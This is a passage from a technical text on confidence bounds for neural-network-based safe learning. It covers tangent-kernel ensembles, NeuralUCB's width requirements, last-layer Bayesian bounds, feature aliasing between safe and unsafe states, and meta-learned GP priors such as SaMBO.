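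With the correction, the noise-free bound $B\sigma(x)$ can be used for safety, where *B* is measured under the tangent kernel. The result still does not fully apply to an ensemble of five trained networks, for three reasons. First, the proof needs infinite width, and He and colleagues do not work out the corrections for finite width. Second, *B* cannot be determined from the network. Third, the spread of five members is a rough estimate of σ even in the ideal case. At any one input, the spread has a 5% chance of being below 0.38σ, and raising that threshold to 0.8σ takes about 40 members.

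### Random prior functions

Osband and colleagues had earlier introduced random prior functions for reinforcement learning. Each ensemble member is trained on targets with random noise added, and a penalty pulls it towards its own random function. This produces exact posterior samples if the model is linear in its weights, which an ordinary network isn't. He and colleagues show that even in the infinite-width limit, the ensemble's spread is no larger than that of the tangent-kernel posterior, because the method doesn't account for the difference between Θ and $k_0$.

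Ciosek and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation by Fitting Prior Networks*, found an argument that does not need a wide network. Draw a random function $p$ from a prior, and train a network $\hat p$ to imitate it using only its values at the training inputs. The mismatch at a new input then serves as a measure of uncertainty. On average over draws of $p$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(p(x)-\hat p(x))^2\big]=\sigma^2(x)+\mathbb E\big[(\mu_p(x)-\hat p(x))^2\big]\ \ge\ \sigma^2(x),$$

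where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma^2$ are the posterior mean and variance given the values of $p$ at the data. The inequality holds because no predictor has a smaller mean squared error than the posterior mean. If the posterior variance is 0.25 and imperfect training adds a squared error of 0.1, the method reports 0.35. Poor training therefore makes the estimate more cautious, whatever the architecture.

This is an advantage over the spread of a plain ensemble, which can be far too small. But the inequality holds for an average over many random functions, and a few draws can still underestimate that average. The inequality also covers only the width of the band, while the kernel theorem needs the band's centre to be the GP mean for the true function, and a trained network may predict something else. An engineer can check the number of draws, but can't tell from the trained network whether the true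 function resembles the prior.

### NeuralUCB and the width it needs

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, build a confidence band from a single network. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, is for contextual bandits, in which a learner repeatedly sees several options, each described by a list of numbers, picks one and observes its reward. For a network of width $m$, the band is

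$$f(x;\theta_t)\pm\beta_t\sqrt{g_t(x)^\top Z_t^{-1}g_t(x)/m},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the current weights and $Z_t$ is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of $gg^\top/m$ over past choices. The square root measures how much the gradient at $x$ differs from those at inputs the learner has already tried. NeuralUCB picks the option with the highest upper edge. In principle, a safe learner could test the lower edge instead.

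The paper proves that, with high probability, the weights stay in a suitable confidence set in every round. With λ = 1, the proof requires a width $m$ of at least $T^7L^{21}$ times a constant and a logarithmic factor, for $T$ rounds and $L$ layers. For the drone's 30 flights and a two-layer network, $T^7L^{21}$ is already about $5\times10^{16}$. The width must be this large because the proof's correction terms shrink only as $m^{-1/6}$, so making them ten times smaller takes a network about a million times wider.

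Zhou and colleagues ran their synthetic tests for 10,000 rounds with a width of 20, where $T^7L^{21}$ is about $2\times10^{34}$. They note that the theoretical requirement is probably not tight. They also replaced $\beta_t$ with a constant and reported the best of four values between 0.01 and 10. NeuralUCB learned well, but it did not use the confidence band from the theorem, and neither did SafeOpt with β = 2.

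The experiments also included a version that used the gradients from the start of training as fixed features. It did worse than NeuralUCB, so the network benefited from changing its features during training. The proof, however, requires a network so wide that its features barely change.

### The norm bound returns

NeuralUCB's theorem requires something like a norm bound, although its only stated assumption about the reward is that it lies between 0 and 1. The scaling factor contains a number *S* that must be at least $\sqrt{2h^\top H^{-1}h}$, where $h$ lists the true rewards of all the options the learner will see and $H$ is their tangent-kernel matrix. This expression has the same form as an RKHS norm on a finite set of points. If two options have a kernel correlation of 0.9999 and rewards of 1 and 0, *S* must be at least 100. The learner would have to know the rewards to calculate this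 minimum.

*S* can also grow with the number of options. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows that for some rewards, NeuralUCB's bound on regret is at least $\sqrt{K/2}\,T$ with $K$ options per round, ignoring constants. With two or more options, that is at least $T$, the most any learner can lose.

Kassraie and Krause (2021), in *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret*, explicitly assume that the reward function has norm at most *B* under the tangent kernel. They then prove a confidence bound for a network whose width is polynomial in the number of rounds $T$. For a fully connected network whose inputs have $d$ coordinates and are scaled to length 1, their bound on the information gain $\gamma$ grows roughly as $T^{(d-1)/d}$. NeuralUCB's regret bound grows roughly as $\gamma\sqrt T$. In ten dimensions this is $T^{1.4}$, which exceeds the largest possible regret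 once $T$ is large.

Their own algorithm has a bound of about $\sqrt{\gamma T}$, so the bound on its average loss per round shrinks as $T^{-1/(2d)}$. This is an improvement, but in ten dimensions halving the average bound takes about a million times as many rounds. For a safe learner, the earlier argument that the band must narrow requires γ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$, and the growth rate here does not meet that condition when $d \ge 2$.

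*Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) bounds the difference between a wide but finite network and its tangent kernel for smooth activation functions. This bound could in principle supply the extra margin that a finite network needs.

The width condition is easy to check, and a practical network fails it. An engineer can also measure how far the features have moved by comparing the gradients before and after training, but only at chosen inputs. The norm condition is as hard to establish as it is for SafeOpt. For some architectures the tangent kernel has an exact formula, so one can avoid the width condition by using that kernel in an ordinary GP. The theorem then applies again, but the GP needs a matrix with one row per measurement.

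### Why low regret is not safety

Regret bounds limit the total reward that a learner loses. Suppose each crash adds 1 to the regret and every other trial adds nothing. A learner that crashes 100 times in 10,000 trials then has a regret of $\sqrt T=100$, which would count as an excellent result. The same $\sqrt T$ bound would allow 1,000 crashes in a million trials, so the number of crashes can keep growing while the crash rate falls to zero.

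NeuralUCB's regret proof contains a confidence set, but proofs for ensembles can rely on a weaker property. *Ensemble Sampling for Linear Bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2024) studies a learner that keeps several linear models, each fitted to the data with its own random disturbances. In each round, the learner picks one model at random and takes the action with the highest reward under that model. The paper proves that an ensemble of order $d\log T$ members is enough for a regret of order $(d\log T)^{5/2}\sqrt T$. For $d=10$ features and $T=10{,}000$ rounds, $d\log T$ is about 92.

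The learner keeps exploring because some ensemble members overestimate the reward of good actions often enough. A safety proof instead requires that the lower edge of the band never be above the true value at an action the learner certifies. An ensemble can overestimate often enough to keep the learner exploring and still fail this requirement.

The theorem also requires the reward to be linear in known features, and inspecting a trained network cannot establish this. If the features are known, ordinary linear regression already gives a band with uniform coverage, so a safe learner does not need the ensemble.

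### Guarantees for the last layer

In most regression networks, the hidden layers turn an input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$, and the final layer outputs a weighted sum of them. A Bayesian last layer keeps the features fixed and applies Bayesian linear regression to the weights. A deep kernel instead applies a GP kernel to the features, so the model can also represent nonlinear functions of them.

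Suppose that the features are fixed before the learner collects its data, and that the true function is $f(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$ for some weights of length at most *B*. The kernel bound then applies to the last layer without any condition on the network's width. With $p$ features whose vector has length at most 1, the information gain is at most

$$\gamma_T\le\frac p2\ln\Big(1+\frac{T}{p\lambda}\Big).$$

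For 50 features, 1,000 measurements and λ = 1, this is about 76, so with *B* = 2 and δ = 0.01 the scaling factor is about 14.8. Computing a variance takes about 2,500 operations regardless of the number of measurements, so the last layer also avoids the computation an exact GP requires.

Keeping the features fixed is straightforward if they come from a simulator or earlier recordings, but it means the network cannot be trained further on the scores the learner uses for its safety test. In the martingale proof, the gambler's functions do not depend on the noise. Further training can change the features to fit that noise, and the last layer's σ does not account for this.

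Existing algorithms often keep training the network. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier bandit methods that learned features with a deep network and explored with a linear model on top. These worked well but had no regret guarantees. *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2024) analyses the regret of such a method. Its proof still relies on the theory of wide networks, because it assumes that the network's gradient is stable and that the tangent-kernel matrix is non-singular.

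The requirement that the features contain the true function is harder to meet. Suppose they miss it by at most ε everywhere, so that $f(x)=w^\top\phi(x)+r(x)$ with $|r(x)|\le\varepsilon$. The misfit enters the predicted mean in the same way as noise, but it need not average out. The band remains valid if it becomes

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\Big(\beta_t+\varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}\Big)\sigma_t(x)+\varepsilon.$$

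With ε = 0.05, 400 measurements and λ = 1, the scaling factor rises by 1 and the band widens by another 0.05 on each side. A small misfit is therefore tolerable if its size is known. But ε must also hold in states the learner has never visited, and a small training error doesn't establish that.

### When a safe and an unsafe state look the same

The worst misfit occurs when the features map a safe state and an unsafe one to the same point. For example, a car's camera network that learned its features on dry roads may produce identical features for dry and wet asphalt, because nothing in its training depended on the difference. At a given speed, a bend might have a true safety score of 1 when dry and −1 when wet, with a safety threshold of 0.

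Suppose the shared feature vector has length 1 and the car measures the dry bend 100 times, with noise of standard deviation 1. With λ = 1, the model's standard deviation at the dry bend falls to about 0.1. If every score equals its expected value, the model's mean there is 0.99. The wet bend has the same feature vector, so the model gives it the same mean and standard deviation. For *B* = 3 and δ = 0.01, the version of the bound that uses the actual measurements gives β ≈ 6.7. The band at the wet bend then runs from about 0.32 to 1.66, so the car certifies that bend as safe and crashes there.

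More measurements on the dry road narrow the band around the wrong value. Increasing *B* is not a principled fix either, because every function of these features has the same value at both bends. The true function has no finite norm under this kernel, so the theorem does not apply.

If the features differ only slightly, a valid *B* exists but may be very large. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a function's values at two states differ by at most *B* times the distance between their features. If two states' scores differ by 2 and their features are 0.01 apart, *B* must therefore be at least 200.

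Exploration may not reveal the mistake. Caron and colleagues prove that exploration bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about the dynamics. This is desirable if the model's uncertainty is right. But if the wet and dry bends have identical features, the bonus for the wet bend disappears as the car learns about the dry one.

One fix is to add an ordinary kernel on the raw inputs to the kernel on the learned features. Suppose the added kernel has a variance of 0.25 and no correlation between the two bends. After the same 100 measurements, the standard deviation at the wet bend is about 0.68 instead of 0.1. The smallest norm that allows scores of 1 and −1 is now 2.83, so *B* = 3 is valid for these two states. The band runs from about −3.8 to 5.4, so the wet bend fails the safety test. This slows exploration, because measurements at one state now reduce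 uncertainty less at other states with similar learned features.

An engineer can search for distinct states with nearly identical features and check in a simulator whether each is safe. This can expose a bad feature map, but cannot prove that the remaining states are free of the problem. The method also requires sensors that detect the difference between states. If the camera image is the same on wet and dry roads, no kernel on that image can distinguish them.

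### Priors learned from earlier tasks

Data from related systems can help an engineer choose a deep kernel. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021) note in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* that earlier methods for learning from related tasks were often "grossly overconfident". Their method, F-PACOH, uses neural networks for the mean and kernel functions of a GP prior. It trains the networks to fit data from earlier tasks and penalises differences between the learned prior and a plain GP prior at randomly chosen inputs. The learned prior therefore stays close to the plain one where the earlier tasks provide little information.

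The plain GP still needs a length-scale and a variance. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) choose both from the earlier data. For each task, they fit the GP to the first few measurements and count how many of the later ones fall within its intervals. They repeat this for every possible split and for 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%. They then choose the setting with the smallest average standard deviation among those that reach the stated coverage every time.

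Each check requires fitting many GPs, so the search skips settings that are likely to fail. A longer length-scale or a smaller variance generally makes the intervals less cautious, so if one pair of settings fails, the search can discard every pair with both a longer length-scale and a smaller variance. In the robot example, 20 checks brought the search very close to the best safe setting.

The full method, SaMBO, gives the learned prior to SafeOpt or to GoOSE, a variant that expands the safe set only where this could lead to a better setting. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues tested it on two families of artificial functions and on a simulated positioning robot for inspecting computer chips. The robot had three gains to tune and a limit on vibrations. SaMBO found good settings much faster than SafeOpt and GoOSE with plain kernels, and there were no safety violations. On the robot task, they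 also tried GoOSE with a grid of kernel settings, and every setting that passed the coverage check produced a safe run.

This check can be done before the new system runs, so it is more useful than a norm bound that can't be verified. But it measures pointwise coverage on earlier tasks, and a safe learner needs uniform coverage on the next one. The robot's prior came from 20 tasks. Even if a band had contained the whole function on all 20, and the tasks were independent draws from the same source as the next one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 14%. The true limit is higher because the kernel was chosen on those same tasks.

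Another weakness is that the earlier data contained only safe measurements, taken from SafeOpt runs with cautious, hand-chosen kernels. This is realistic, but the check therefore never tests coverage in the unsafe region. The method also needs somebody to have explored the earlier systems safely without it. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail to ensure safety if there are too few data or if the new task differs systematically from the old ones.
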